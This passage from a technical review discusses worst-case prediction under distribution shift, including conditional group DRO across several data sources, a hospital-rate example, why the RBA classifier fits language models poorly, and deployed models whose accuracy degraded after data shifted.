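The evidence so far is synthetic. Venkatesh and colleagues simulated 20 environments and 10 labellers, and found that the distances between all 40,000 pairs of worlds stayed within their theoretical limits. The simulation checks the geometry of the set, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained against the set predicts better or has better-calibrated confidence on real data.

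### Learning from several source populations

Data from several places can supply the alternative labellings, so that nobody has to invent them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, assume labelled data from several sources and unlabelled inputs from the target. If P₁, …, P_L are the labellings of the L sources, the adversary can use any labelling of the form

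q(y|x) = γ₁P₁(y|x) + … + γ_L P_L(y|x),

where the weights γ are non-negative, add up to 1 and are the same for every input. The predictor then minimises its worst-case log loss on the target inputs. An older method, group DRO, mixes whole source populations, inputs included, and makes no use of the target inputs.

Suppose two hospitals treat the same kind of patient, and the treatment works for 90% of them at one and 30% at the other. The adversary can choose any rate in between, so the safest prediction for a third hospital is 50%. If the rates are instead 90% and 70%, the safest prediction is 70%, with a loss of at most 0.88 bits. But if the third hospital's true rate is 40%, which is outside that range, the loss is 1.25 bits.

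Unlike the RBA classifier, the predictor therefore becomes uncertain where the sources disagree, not where data are scarce. With a single source, the adversary has no choice, and the method reduces to fitting an ordinary model for the target inputs. The prediction would also be confident if several sources shared the same blind spot.

The method still needs an estimate of the density ratio for each source, but it is less sensitive to errors in that estimate. Guo and colleagues combine the ratio with a separate estimate of each source's labelling, so that errors in the two estimates have only a second-order effect on the loss.

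In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues' method had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO or ordinary training on the pooled data, whatever the proportions of the two sources. However, the method minimises that same loss, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform under a labelling outside the set. In further simulations, the error in the fitted coefficients shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as n, the number of examples per source, grew from 200 to 2,000. They also construct confidence intervals for the coefficients, which is difficult because small changes in the data can abruptly change the adversary's choice. These intervals describe uncertainty about the model, not about a new patient's label.

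### Language models and deployed systems

None of the studies discussed above applies the RBA classifier to a large language model. The first obstacle is the density ratio, because nobody can readily write down the density of a prompt, either in the training text or in use. A developer could instead estimate the ratio by training a classifier to separate training text from users' prompts, as Yu, Liu and others did for images. But new names, dates and formats would make many prompts easy to recognise, so their estimated ratios would be close to zero.

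A uniform prediction is also of little use for generating text. A model that chooses uniformly among 100,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words) would have a loss of 16.6 bits per token and produce nonsense. A language model would need something like the base distribution in robust regression. The method suits narrow tasks better, such as classifying prompts as harmful or harmless, where there are few labels and a fifty-fifty prediction could trigger human review.

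The covariate shift assumption is also doubtful for many prompts. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" depends on the date and the country, which the prompt may not mention. People also disagree about how to label text. Venkatesh and colleagues cite research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and disagreement of at least 40% was common for ambiguous examples. If different people label the source and target data, this disagreement can change how the same text is labelled.

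Deployed systems suffer from the problem that worst-case prediction is meant to address. Cai and colleagues cite a sepsis prediction model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, that performed substantially worse than its vendor had claimed. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US online retailer that used a model to identify customers likely to leave. The model became much less accurate for customers who joined after a marketing campaign, and a later analysis found changes in both the mix of customers and the relation between their characteristics and their behaviour. The retailer discovered the drop in accuracy only months later, when it could see who had left. Neither case involved a predictor like Liu and Ziebart's, and none of the studies above documents one in regular use.
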